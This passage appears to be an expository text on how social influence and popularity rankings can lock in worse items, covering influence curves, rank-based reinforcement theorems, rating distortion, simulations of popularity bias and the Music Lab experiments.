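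The influence curve in this example is the straight line f(x) = 7.5% + x/2, which crosses the diagonal only at 15%. Raising the crowd's weight from 50% to 90% makes the line steeper, but it still crosses only at 15%. Lock-in is impossible as long as people give some fixed weight, however small, to their own preferences.

The weight people give the crowd determines how long self-correction takes. By the formula for the expected change, a worse option that has 95% of the first 100 choices loses its majority after about 520 total choices if that weight is 50%, and after about 390,000 if it is 90%. Few answers or songs get that many votes, so an early lead gained by chance would in practice be permanent.

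A curved line can cross the diagonal more than once. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild technical conditions, a worse option can lock in if and only if its influence curve rises above the diagonal somewhere to the right of 50%. One of their examples is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve in which a parameter b sets the strength of social influence. The table gives the probability that the next person chooses the worse option when 40% would choose it at equal popularity.

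| Current share of the worse option | Next choice, weaker influence (b = 2) | Next choice, stronger influence (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 60% | 49.9% | 59.7% |
| 70% | 59.7% | 76.8% |
| 90% | 76.8% | 94.2% |

With the weaker influence, every probability in the table is lower than the current share, so the worse option always loses an early lead. It ends up with about 13% of choices, compared with the 40% it would get at equal popularity, so the options are ranked correctly but social influence greatly exaggerates the gap between them.

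With the stronger influence, the worse option's share has a tipping point just above 60%. The share tends to fall to about 1% if it is below that point and rise to about 96% if it is above. The worse option can lock in only if it gets past the tipping point, which is much more likely when few people have voted. If the first 10 people chose without seeing scores, the chance that at least 7 would pick the worse option is about 5%. If the first 100 did, the chance that at least 61 would pick it is less than one in 10,000. In this model, hiding the scores from the first 100 voters would make lock-in very unlikely without changing how later voters respond to scores.

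Gelastopoulos and colleagues also show that a sudden jump in the curve at the point where an option gains a majority can produce lock-in, even if influence is otherwise modest. Such jumps matter for ranked lists because an item that overtakes another by one vote also takes its position.

Van de Rijt excludes this effect by assuming that people can consider an unpopular option as easily as a popular one, which is not true of ranked lists. He argues that most undeserved leads correct themselves under this assumption.

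### Rankings that respond only to rank

*Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) studies the case where each item's chance of getting the next vote depends only on the current order of the items. A lead of one vote therefore gives the same advantage as a lead of a thousand.

In one model, each item has a fixed appeal, and each position in the list adds a bonus. The probability that an item gets the next vote is its appeal plus its bonus, divided by the total for all items. If two items have appeals of 3 and 2, the better one would get 60% of votes without any bonus.

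Suppose the better item has a score of 3, the worse item has a score of 2, and first place adds a bonus of 2. If the better item leads, it has 3 + 2 = 5 against 2 and gets 71% of new votes. If the worse item leads, it has 2 + 2 = 4 against 3 and gets 57%. Whichever item leads tends to extend its lead, so either order can become permanent.

When the bonus for leading is only 0.5, a worse item in the lead has 2.5 against the better item's 3. It gets 45% of new votes, so its lead tends to shrink and the better item eventually overtakes it. When the better item leads, it has 3.5 against 2 and gets 64% of new votes, so only this order can be final.

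The general rule for two items follows directly. A worse item can stay first for ever only if

worse item's appeal + bonus for first place > better item's appeal + bonus for second place

Rearranging this gives

bonus for first place − bonus for second place > better item's appeal − worse item's appeal

A worse item's lead can become permanent only if the gap between the bonuses exceeds the gap in appeal. In the example the appeal gap is 1, so a bonus gap of 2 is large enough and a gap of 0.5 is not. If the bonus gap is exactly 1, a worse item in the lead gets new votes at the same rate as its rival. Its lead then rises and falls like the winnings in a fair coin-tossing game, which always return to zero eventually, so the lead cannot be permanent.

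With a bonus of 2, the worse item can lock in a lead, but it usually doesn't. When the items are level, they share first place and both get the bonus, so the next vote goes to the better item with probability 5/9 and to the worse one with probability 4/9. Once one vote ahead, the better item has a 60% chance of never being caught, compared with 25% for the worse item. The worse item therefore takes the lead and keeps it with probability 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/9, against 5/9 × 3/5 = 1/3 for the better item. Otherwise they draw level and the contest starts again. The better item is three times as likely to win, so the worse item finishes first 25% of the time overall.

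A head start changes these odds quickly. If the worse item starts k votes ahead, it finishes first with probability 1 − 0.75^(k+1), which is 68% for a lead of three votes and 96% for a lead of ten. An early lead of ten votes can therefore decide the final order, even though ten votes would be a trivial margin after thousands of people had voted.

### Which orders can be final

Analytis and colleagues prove that the ranking eventually stops changing for any number of items, provided that being ahead helps in a certain sense. In every pair, at least one item must gain faster on average than the other whenever it is ahead, whatever the order of the remaining items. If this holds for only one item in the pair, that item must also have some chance of pulling ahead from a tie. (The theorem also requires the gains to have a finite variance, which is automatic when each person can give an item at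 most one vote.)

The reason is that each time such an item takes the lead, there is some minimum chance that it never loses it again. If that chance is 10%, the probability that the item takes and loses the lead 50 times is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The probability that the two items keep trading places forever is zero. Each then gains votes at the rate for its final position, so a locked-in ranking looks steadier and better supported as votes accumulate.

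An early lead does not always help. If people preferred to vote for whichever of two options was behind, the lead would keep switching between them and each would end up with half the votes. A site where people don't bother to vote for a clear favourite might be closer to this than to lock-in.

When chance can separate any two items, an order can be permanent only if each item gains votes faster than the one directly below it. Suppose items A, B and C have appeals of 4, 3 and 2, and the first, second and third positions carry bonuses of 3, 0.5 and 0. The six possible orders give the following results.

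| Order | Appeal plus bonus, from top to bottom | Can it be final? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7, 3.5, 2 | Yes |
| B, A, C | 6, 4.5, 2 | Yes |
| C, A, B | 5, 4.5, 3 | Yes |
| A, C, B | 7, 2.5, 3 | No |
| B, C, A | 6, 2.5, 4 | No |
| C, B, A | 5, 3.5, 4 | No |

Any of the three can finish first, even C, which then gets 40% of votes although its natural share is 22%. The other two always end up in the right order, because the difference between the second and third bonuses is too small to keep them in the wrong one. So if first place has a strong advantage, a list can be reliable everywhere except at the top, the part most readers use.

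These results hold for any starting scores, as long as every item always has some chance of gaining on the others. Each order marked "Yes" is then possible from any starting point, though it may be extremely unlikely. In the two-item example with a bonus of 2, a better item that is ten votes ahead still has about one chance in 38,000 of finishing second.

### From bonuses to readers who scroll

It is convenient to model the advantage of first place as a bonus added to an item's appeal, but multiplying the appeal fits the answers in the opening example better. Analytis and colleagues also consider the multiplicative case, using the search-engine formula described earlier to model a site that ranks items by total clicks. Their theorem applies to this ranking, so it also stops changing.

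For two items, a worse item can keep first place only if

exposure in first place / exposure in second place > better item's approval rate / worse item's approval rate

In the opening example, the worse answer can stay on top forever because the exposure ratio of 2.5 (100% against 40%) is larger than the approval ratio of 1.5 (30% against 20%).

In this model, if a reader's decisions about the two answers are independent and the site breaks ties at random, the early answer's three-vote lead becomes permanent about 88% of the time. If both answers had started level, the worse one would have finished on top about 26% of the time. Most of the problem in this example therefore comes from one answer arriving later than the other.

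Exposure falls more steeply with position on some sites than on others, and experiments that control position can estimate how steeply. The model also assumes a fixed set of items, which limits where it applies. The front pages of Reddit and Hacker News keep adding new items and discounting old ones, so their order never settles. The model better fits lists sorted by an undiscounted total. Analytis and colleagues mention two such cases, Reddit's former practice of ordering comments by upvotes and Google Scholar's ordering of articles by citations.

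A site could try to remove lock-in by dividing each item's clicks by its estimated exposure. This would work in the model, where clicks depend only on position and quality. Analytis and colleagues point out that it may not be enough if people also value an item more because it is popular or take its rank as a sign of its quality. The corrected clicks would still include the effect of popularity on people's judgement.

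### Average ratings that settle in the wrong place

Many shops and review sites display an average rating, which, unlike a total, does not automatically grow with exposure. Some earlier models suggested that the average would correct itself given enough ratings. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show that whether it does depends on who follows the crowd.

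In their model, people rate an item one after another, and each sees the average x of all earlier ratings. A person whose private rating is r posts the rating

R = λx + (1 − λ)r

The weight λ measures how much the displayed average influences that person, from 0, where the person posts the private rating unchanged, to 1, where the person repeats the average. Both λ and r can differ from person to person, but neither depends on x. The measure of quality is again independent votes, here the average private rating μ, which the item would receive if nobody saw earlier ratings.

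Writing E for an average over all raters, the expected next rating is

E[λ]x + E[(1 − λ)r]

This is the influence curve for ratings. It is a straight line with a slope of E[λ], so if that slope is less than 1, the line crosses the diagonal once. The displayed average settles at the crossing, R*, where the expected next rating equals the current average:

R* = E[λ]R* + E[(1 − λ)r]

Solving for R* gives

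R* = E[(1 − λ)r] / (1 − E[λ])

The covariance Cov(λ, r) is defined as E[λr] − E[λ]μ. It is positive if people with high private ratings are easier to influence than others, and negative if people with low private ratings are. Since E[(1 − λ)r] = μ − E[λr], the numerator equals μ(1 − E[λ]) − Cov(λ, r), and therefore

R* = μ − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − E[λ])

If the covariance is zero, the displayed average converges to μ, even when influence is strong and varies from person to person. If influence is correlated with what people privately think of the item, the average converges to a value other than μ. This happens because R* is an average of private ratings in which each person has a weight of 1 − λ, as the formula before last shows. People who resist influence count for more, because those who follow the crowd mostly repeat the displayed average.

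If 60% of viewers would privately give a film five stars and 40% would give it two, the average private rating is 3.8. If the admirers are confident and give the displayed average a weight of 0.2, while the critics doubt themselves and give it 0.6, the average weight is 0.36 and the covariance between weight and private rating is −0.288. The displayed average then settles at 3.8 + 0.288/0.64, or 4.25 stars.

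This can also put two items in the wrong order. If a second film has a private average of 4.0 and its raters are all equally easy to influence, it settles at 4.0 and ranks below the first film. Two items swap places whenever the difference between their distortions outweighs the difference between their private averages. The order stays correct if every item has the same distortion, but there is little reason to expect that unless the covariance is zero.

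If the site deleted all its ratings and started again, the first film would overtake the second again, so the wrong order here does not result from an early accident. A few fake early ratings would have no lasting effect on either film, because each can settle in only one place. To change the result permanently, someone would have to keep adding fake ratings. The model assumes that influence and opinion are correlated, but the paper does not measure how strongly they are correlated on any real site.

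Early ratings can have permanent effects if the weight λ also depends on the displayed average. But if people ignore an average that is far from their own opinion because it seems unreliable, there is still only one possible outcome. A rise of one star in the displayed average raises each person's posted rating by less than one star, so the influence curve is never steep enough to cross the diagonal upwards.

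It is also plausible that raters do the opposite and defer more to the displayed average when it is further from their own opinion. Someone who hated a hotel that others loved may conclude that their stay was unusual. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, half of raters would privately give an item 0 and the other half would give it 1. If the displayed average is 0.8, those who would give 0 are far from it and might defer completely, posting 0.8. Those who would give 1 are close to it and might give it a weight of only 0.25, posting 0.95. New ratings then average 0.875, so the displayed average rises. If it were 0.2 instead, new ratings would average 0.125 by the same reasoning, and it would fall. The private average of 0.5 is therefore a tipping point, and the displayed average moves away from it.

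Kontalexi and colleagues simulated less extreme versions of this response. In one simulation, the same 10,000 people rated an item in a different random order on each run, and the average rating settled near one of two widely separated values, depending on who rated first. This happened only when private opinions were sufficiently polarised. In a series of cases where private opinions averaged 0.7, each less polarised crowd always reached a single result, but it still differed from 0.7.

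## Simulations of how much a ranking should rely on popularity

The theorems of Analytis and colleagues identify the orders in which a ranking can settle, but not how long settling takes or the quality of the items people choose in the meantime. Researchers use simulations to study lists with a thousand items, readers who look at only a few of them, and new posts every hour, because these are hard to handle with algebra. They program artificial users with simple rules and let them make thousands or millions of choices. Because the researchers set each item's quality, they can compare it directly with the final ranking, which is impossible on a live site. But the results follow from the rules, so they are only as reliable as the evidence that people behave that way.

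### When following popularity raises average quality

Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a market of 1,000 items, each with a random quality between 0 and 1. Users arrive one at a time and pick an item. A fixed share of choices follow popularity and the rest follow quality. In a choice by quality, an item of quality 0.8 is twice as likely to win as one of quality 0.4. Quality here means how often people would choose an item without knowing its popularity, which is a form of independent-vote quality. In a choice by popularity, the item in position r has a chance proportional to

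r^(−α)

The exponent α sets how steeply attention decreases down the list. At α = 0 every position gets equal attention, and at α = 3 almost all of it goes to the top.

If every choice follows quality, the chosen items have an average quality of 2/3. Choices based on popularity can raise that average only if their own average is above 2/3. The table gives the average they would reach if the list were exactly in order of quality.

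| α | Popularity-based choices that go to first place | Their average quality if the order were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 83% | above 0.99 |

In simulations that ran for 100 million choices, popularity raised average quality only when α was close to 1, and the best result came when about 30% of choices followed popularity. Popularity lowered average quality whenever α was below 1. At α = 0.5, even a perfect ranking would not help, because readers who follow it still pick too many items from far down the list. At α = 3, a perfect ranking would help greatly, but the actual ranking was poor. Most popularity-based choices went to whichever item got ahead first, and the ranking settled before the choices based on quality could show much about which items were better.

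Even then, the top of the list was unreliable. The model gives items position bonuses like those described earlier. With 30% of choices following popularity and α = 1, first place adds 4 percentage points to an item's chance of being chosen next, and second place adds 2. Choices based on quality add only 0.14 points even for a perfect item, so any item that gets well ahead in first place can stay there. Popularity can still raise the average because 87% of popularity-based choices go to lower positions, where the bonuses differ less and quality matters more. The rank correlation between popularity and quality also stayed high at moderate levels of popularity, but with 1,000 items, a bad one in first place barely changes this correlation.

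The 30% figure depends on how long the simulation runs. In an earlier version of the study, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) stopped the simulation after a million votes and found a best share of about 40%. A real site with 1,000 items might never collect the 100 million votes simulated in the later version.

An experiment supports the assumption that attention falls with position. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's r/popular. Posts lower in the list got about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. Their opinions of the posts' quality did not change with rank. The experiment did not test whether following popularity 30% of the time is best. The 30% result also relies on users being able to choose by quality from all 1,000 items, which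 no reader could do.

### Readers who compare a few items

*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta et al., 2022) uses a more realistic model of how readers choose. Popularity determines which items a reader inspects, by the same rule r^(−α), and the reader then picks the best of them. All readers in the model agree on which items are better.

If α = 0, readers inspect random items, and comparing just two each is enough to put the whole list in the right order after enough choices. Among 100 films, the best one is chosen whenever a reader inspects it, which gives it 2% of all choices. The second-best gets 1.98%.

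A mild bias towards popular films can prevent this. Suppose α = 0.5, readers compare two films, and the second-best film is in first place with the best film just below it. The second-best film then gets 10.1% of choices and the best only 7.5%. The best film wins when a reader compares the two, but a reader who inspects either usually compares it with one of the 98 worse films, and the film in first place wins more of these comparisons because readers inspect it more often. Readers would have to compare at least nine films to guarantee that the best film ends up first. For any α above 0 and up to 1, the number they must compare grows without limit as the catalogue grows.

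When α is large, it is again enough for readers to compare two films, because most see the top two together and pick the better one. But this may take a very long time to affect the ranking. If α = 3 and the best film starts in 50th place, only about one reader in 25,000 inspects it. In simulations with ten items, rankings generally took longer to stabilize when the popularity bias was stronger.

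Moderate popularity bias therefore looks helpful in one model and harmful in the other, partly because the two studies use different standards. Ciampaglia and colleagues measured the average quality of what people chose, which hardly changes if the two best films swap places. Gaeta and colleagues required that no such swap could last. In their model too, a stronger popularity bias raises average quality as long as the films are ranked in the right order.

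These results depend on the assumption that readers always pick the best item they inspect. If α = 0 and most readers compare two films, the second-best film can stay on top when one reader in 5,000 skips the comparison and takes the current bestseller. A film of middling quality can stay on top if about 1% of readers do this. The assumption looks too generous, because a false popularity label swayed some people in the dot-counting experiment.

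### Items that gain from being scarce

Popularity ranking can also favour an item because there are few others like it. Suppose 30 out of 100 readers want left-leaning news. If there are three left-leaning sources, each gets about ten of these readers' clicks, but if there are 17, each gets fewer than two. The three sources therefore rise to the top, where readers with no preference also click on them. In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) showed that a small class of items can attract more clicks in total than a large class would. In their simulations of 100 clicks on 20 items, this happened even when seven times as many users preferred the other class.

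They also tested the idea on 786 people, who each clicked on one of 20 buttons for pictures of dogs or cats. The dogs started at the bottom. For half the groups, the order then followed the number of clicks, and for the other half it never changed.

| Dog pictures among the 20 | Clicks on dogs, fixed order | Clicks on dogs, popularity order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
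| 3 | 27% | 71% |

Under popularity ranking, three dog pictures attracted more clicks than 17. Eight attracted even more, but that group happened to have more dog lovers (65%, against 55% in the groups with three and 17). The experiment supports the two assumptions behind the effect, that people favour the top of the list and that they favour their own kind of item. However, each row's popularity result comes from a single group of about 100 people, and another group might have produced a different ranking.

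Scarce items can be good or bad, so the effect helps if they are the few correct pages on a subject and does harm if they are a few false stories that some readers seek out. Germano and colleagues point out that removing some of those stories could increase the total traffic to the rest.

### Trying unseen items

The models described so far start with a fixed set of items. On a live site, new items arrive without votes, and a ranking by popularity gives them little chance to earn any. The site can show readers items already known to be good, or use some of their attention to find better ones.

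Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of readers like the best known item. One in ten new items would please 50% of readers, and the others would please 10%. Showing ten new items to 100 readers each, instead of the best known item, loses 180 likes on the nine bad ones and gains 20 on the good one, a net loss of 160. Showing the good item from then on gains 20 likes per 100 readers, so it takes another 800 readers to make up the loss. This would be worthwhile for a reference answer that people read for years, but perhaps not for a news story that is out of date by evening.

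In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) studied this trade-off for search engines and concluded that inserting a modest number of unseen pages at random positions improves the average quality of what people view. They also ran a live test with 962 volunteers on a site that ranked jokes by votes. For a random half of the volunteers, the site placed new jokes just below position 20. For the rest, it ranked strictly by popularity. Over 45 days, the share of votes that rated a joke funny was about 60% higher in the first group. This supports the assumption that strict popularity ranking hides good new items, although each ranking rule was tested on only one group of users and so produced only one voting history.

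Because of the few-get-richer effect, the remedy may work less well when a site inserts many new items of the same unusual kind. The items split the readers who like that kind, and none may rise far enough for other readers to notice.

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulates the extent to which early engagement can determine which new posts people see. In the main setting, 1,000 users publish, comment and react for 30 days, each feed shows 12 posts, and posts expire after 36 hours. Users respond to a random post in their feed, so a post's engagement is unrelated to its quality.

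| Ranking rule | Posts that anyone sees | Correlation of early engagement with later exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular on the whole site | 1.8% | 0.98 within two hours |
| Most popular, with priority for accounts the user follows | 74.3% | about 0.77 at its peak |
| Liked by users with similar past likes | 99.4% | below 0.03 |

With site-wide popularity ranking, chance differences in early engagement therefore determined almost all later exposure. However, more than 98% of posts were never shown, so much of the 0.98 correlation probably reflects the contrast between posts that had neither early engagement nor later exposure and the few that had both. The second rule's advantage also shrank in larger simulated populations, where its results approached those of site-wide popularity.

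These results depend on the reactions being random. They show that a popularity ranking can create lasting winners when there is no quality to detect, but not how often a better post would win if readers preferred it. Morini and colleagues did not test their rules on people, and the study of r/popular described earlier found a much weaker connection between comments and rank on a real site.

### Popularity feeds against recency feeds

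Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, gave each post a quality score from −1 to 1. They compared a feed that puts the newest posts first with one that puts the most reshared first, on four simplified platforms with about 10,000 users each. The figures are the average quality of the posts users saw, with a post counted each time it was viewed.

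| Platform design | Newest first | Most reshared first |
|---|---|---|
| Separate communities, as on Reddit | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Friends, groups and pages, as on Facebook | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Followers, as on Twitter | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| One pool of posts for everybody, as on TikTok | 0.382 | 0.032 |

On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms, a post spreads mainly when users reshare it, and the simulated users reshare only posts that meet their own standard of quality. A ranking by reshares therefore favours posts that several users have already judged to be good enough. The improvement depends on the assumption that users reshare for quality. If they reshared whatever made them angry, the same ranking would favour posts that provoke anger.

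On the TikTok-like platform, every new post goes straight to every user, and each feed holds only ten posts. The earliest posts filled the feeds, collected reshares and kept later ones out. The average quality of what users saw therefore depended on which posts came first, and it ranged from −0.243 to 0.439 across ten runs with identical settings. When feeds showed the newest posts first, the ten runs differed by only 0.083. Early posts can keep later ones out this way only if the ranking ignores age. Reddit's published formula would have pushed the first posts down within a day or two.

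The lack of any effect on the Reddit-like platform is weak evidence about Reddit. The simulation had only 2,000 links between 10,000 users and 100 communities, so most users belonged to none. Fewer than 1% of posts were seen by anyone, so neither ranking rule had much to rank. Saeed and colleagues note that no real platform lets researchers vary both its design and its ranking rule, so the comparison has not been tested experimentally.

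### One dishonest reviewer

Early distortions can also be deliberate. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulates one dishonest reviewer who gives five stars to the worst of 50 items and one star to the best. Everyone else rates honestly, but most users prefer to rate items whose displayed average is already high. The attack did the most damage when items had no earlier reviews. With two honest reviews per item it did much less, and with five or ten it had almost no effect on the overall accuracy of the ratings.

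Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If honest reviewers give an item 1.5 stars on average, one false five-star review makes the average 5 if it is the only review, 2.7 after two honest reviews and 1.8 after ten. Fujisaki and Yang suggest that sites delay or reduce the influence of popularity until an item has a minimum number of honest reviews.

They also added contrarian users, who prefer to rate items with low averages. Making 10% of users contrarian removed much of the damage, and larger shares helped only a little more. Contrarians were better at stopping the worst item from rising than at restoring the best one. Fujisaki and Yang say that attacking many items at once does less harm, because it blurs the differences that popularity would amplify, but they do not report that comparison's results.

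The damage from fake early reviews depends on users choosing what to rate by its displayed average. In Kontalexi and colleagues' rating model, where users don't choose this way, a few fake early reviews usually do no lasting harm. Fujisaki and Yang tested their version only in simulation, with a single attacker who acts once, before other users arrive. A seller who kept posting false reviews could do more harm than in their simulations.

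## The Music Lab experiments, in which separate crowds ranked the same songs

A live site produces only one ranking, so nobody can see what different early voters would have put on top. Simulations can rerun the same list many times, but only with artificial users. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment in which separate groups of real people ranked the same songs. Its website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them young Americans, and randomly assigned each visitor to one of several separate copies of the site.

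### Eight histories of the same songs

In eight of the copies, which the researchers called worlds, visitors saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In a ninth, independent world, visitors saw no counts. Visitors picked a song by its title and band name, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. A download worked like an upvote and was the only action later visitors could see.

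The researchers ran this design twice. In the first experiment, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, so a high count did not give a song a better position. In the second, the site showed the songs in a single column, ordered from most to least downloaded in the eight worlds with counts and randomly in the independent world. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, each world with counts had about 700 visitors and each independent world about 1,400. The median visitor played one song and downloaded none, so a minority of visitors determined the rankings.

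The experiments measured a song's quality as its share of all downloads in the independent world, a form of independent-vote quality. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, prefer to call it appeal, since what a group of listeners likes is not necessarily good. The share is also only an estimate, because the first independent world recorded 1,578 downloads, or about 33 per song, and chance alone would typically move a song's count by about six. The counts are precise enough to separate the best songs from the worst but not to order songs of similar appeal.

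The study measured inequality within a world and unpredictability between worlds. Inequality is the Gini coefficient, the average difference in share between two randomly chosen songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads. Unpredictability is the difference between a song's shares in two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all 48 songs. For the independent world, the researchers randomly split the visitors into two halves and compared them. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the values below for the original data.

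| Layout | Gini coefficient | Average difference in a song's share between two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Grid, counts shown | 0.35 | 0.8 points |
| Column, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Column sorted by counts | 0.51 | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 points is large. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was also much wider in the sorted column than in the grid. Even the most equal column world had a higher Gini coefficient (0.45) than the most unequal grid world (0.42).

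Visitors' choices of what to play show how this happened. In the grid, visitors had about a 20% chance of playing the current most popular song and a 7% chance of playing an average one. In the sorted column, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

The comparison between layouts is less reliable than the comparisons within each experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two experiments. They recruited from different parts of a website for teenagers, and the share of female participants rose from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second. Salganik and Watts also report that the increase in unpredictability from the grid to the sorted column narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of showing counts was statistically significant in both experiments.

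Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Middling songs varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share. Songs in the middle of a chart have similar download counts, so a few downloads can move one many places, whereas the songs at the top are far apart. Cornell Alumni Magazine quotes Watts on a song that came first in one world and 40th in another.

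Such reversals must have been rare at the top of the sorted column, because van de Rijt found that the same song was the most popular in seven of the eight worlds. The two layouts also produced similar orders overall. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of each experiment, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.93. However, a real site has only one world, and averaging eight worlds removes much of the luck that affects any one of them.

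### Choosing what to play and what to download

Visitors to Music Lab decided which songs to play and then whether to download them, and the counts could have influenced either decision. Krumme and colleagues conclude that the counts influenced what people played but not whether they downloaded it afterwards. In the second independent world, they found almost no relation between how often people played a song, which could depend on its title, and what share of those listeners downloaded it after hearing it.

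That result is not enough on its own, because nobody in the independent world saw any counts. Salganik and colleagues also report totals that allow a more direct check. In the grid, 30.2% of plays led to a download when counts were visible and 29.3% when they were not. In the column, the figures were 40.1% and 38.8%. If visible popularity strongly affected people's opinions of what they had just heard, the gaps should be larger, since people in the worlds with counts mostly played popular songs. The small gaps could reflect a little herding, or the popular songs could have been slightly better.

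Music Lab therefore resembles the opening example of the two answers, in which people judged honestly but did not give both answers a hearing. Krumme and colleagues built a model on this basis. The chance that the next play goes to song i is proportional to

V × (αA + D)

where V is the advantage of the song's current position, A is the appeal of its title, D is its number of downloads so far, and α sets how much titles count relative to downloads. The listener then downloads the song with a fixed probability that depends only on the song. The A values add up to 1, so titles have the same total weight as α downloads.

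The model fit best with α = 900 for the grid and α = 200 for the sorted column. A typical world in the column layout had about 1,000 downloads by the end, so counts outweighed titles after about a fifth of the downloads. In the grid, counts only just outweighed titles before the experiment ended. With these values, the model closely reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of the real worlds.

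Krumme and colleagues then ran the model of the sorted column for 100,000 plays, 40 times as many as each world in the experiment had. Downloads rose from about 39 per 100 plays to 51, which means the simulated listeners were finding better songs. But the average difference in a song's share between two worlds fell only from 1.2 percentage points to 0.83, whereas without counts it fell to 0.005. If people kept behaving as the model assumes, a larger crowd would choose better songs on average, but a song's success would still depend heavily on which world it was in.

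### An upside-down chart

In the original experiments, any undeserved leads arose by chance. Salganik and Watts created some deliberately in an experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). In two worlds, they let a sorted chart develop and then turned it upside down. The most and least popular songs swapped positions and download counts, as did the second and the 47th, and so on down to the middle. Later visitors saw the false counts and added their own downloads to them.

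For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the most appealing songs eventually recovered, so the chart as a whole did not stay inverted.

Van de Rijt reanalysed the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped places. In 20 of them, the swap favoured the song with less appeal. In all 20, in both worlds, that song received a smaller share of the pair's later downloads than its false count would suggest, so its lead shrank. The original leader had to recover from the bottom of a list that visitors scrolled through. Among the second half of visitors after the swap, the original leader got 75 downloads in one world, against 74 for the song that had taken its place, and 99 against 58 in the other.

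The two accounts of this experiment are compatible. False popularity gave worse songs extra downloads, but not enough to maintain their leads, which lock-in would require. For the musicians, the extra downloads may matter more than the shrinking leads. A score of 75 to 74 between songs from opposite ends of the chart is still a large distortion, and the experiment ended too early to show how long a full recovery would take.

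### Whether the original worlds corrected themselves

Van de Rijt also reanalysed the 2006 experiments. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and calculated the rank correlation of each half with quality. He also drew random samples of the same size from the independent world to show how high the correlation would be without social influence. The table shows his figures averaged over the eight worlds in each experiment.

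| Layout | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, counts shown | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Grid, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Column sorted by counts | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Column, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in all eight grid worlds and in seven of the eight sorted worlds. In the other sorted world, it fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and a song that was not especially popular elsewhere beat the usual winner in both halves. Van de Rijt says this conflicts with his claim of self-correction, though he cannot tell whether it is just noise.

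He suggests that the worlds started badly because 48 unknown songs were too many to try. The first visitors sampled a few, often missed the best ones, and downloaded the best of what they had heard. In his account, the download counts spread these early errors but also helped to correct them. Later visitors could use the counts to find songs that others had liked, so they heard and downloaded better songs.

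The evidence for self-correction is strong in the grid, where the gap to the benchmark shrank from 0.20 to 0.01. In the sorted column the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.09, but nearly half of that improvement came from a fall in the benchmark. The benchmark may also be a little too high in both experiments, because its samples come from the same downloads that define quality. An independent crowd would probably agree slightly less with that measure of quality, so the worlds with counts were probably closer to full correction than the table suggests.

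A rise in the second half may also overstate how much the displayed chart had corrected itself. The second-half figures leave out earlier downloads, but visitors saw a running total that included them. If later visitors chose well, that total would catch up only gradually.

Salganik and colleagues tracked inequality and unpredictability as people arrived, found both relatively stable by the end, and expected more visitors to make little difference. But van de Rijt thought the correction was still under way. Both can be right, because Salganik and colleagues measured shares and van de Rijt measured order, and shares can differ widely between worlds that rank the songs in the same order.

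The same distinction matters when testing how well the independent world predicts success. Salganik and Watts added up the differences between predicted and actual shares for all 48 songs. Guessing that every song would get an equal share of a sorted world gave an average error of 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 2. Using the shares from the independent world reduced the error to 0.65, a 16% improvement. This small improvement doesn't necessarily mean that quality predicted the order of the songs poorly. Visible counts widened the gaps between songs, so even a forecast that put all 48 in the right order could have had a large error.

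Early luck still strongly affected shares in the sorted column. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 30 visitors to each world with everyone who came later. These 30 people were about 4% of a world's visitors and would typically have made about 40 downloads in total.

| Correlation of song shares | Grid | Sorted column |
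|---|---|---|
| First 30 visitors with later visitors | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Independent world with the world as a whole | 0.74 | 0.56 |

In the grid, the first visitors' choices predicted later shares poorly, and the independent world predicted them much better. In the sorted column, about 40 early downloads predicted later shares better than the independent world's 2,192 downloads did. Some of the early visitors' choices must have reflected quality, but such a small sample could not have measured it more accurately than the independent world did. The best explanation is that later visitors played, and then downloaded, the songs that early visitors had put near the top. These correlations depend heavily on the few songs with the largest shares, so they are compatible with an order that was improving across all 48 songs.

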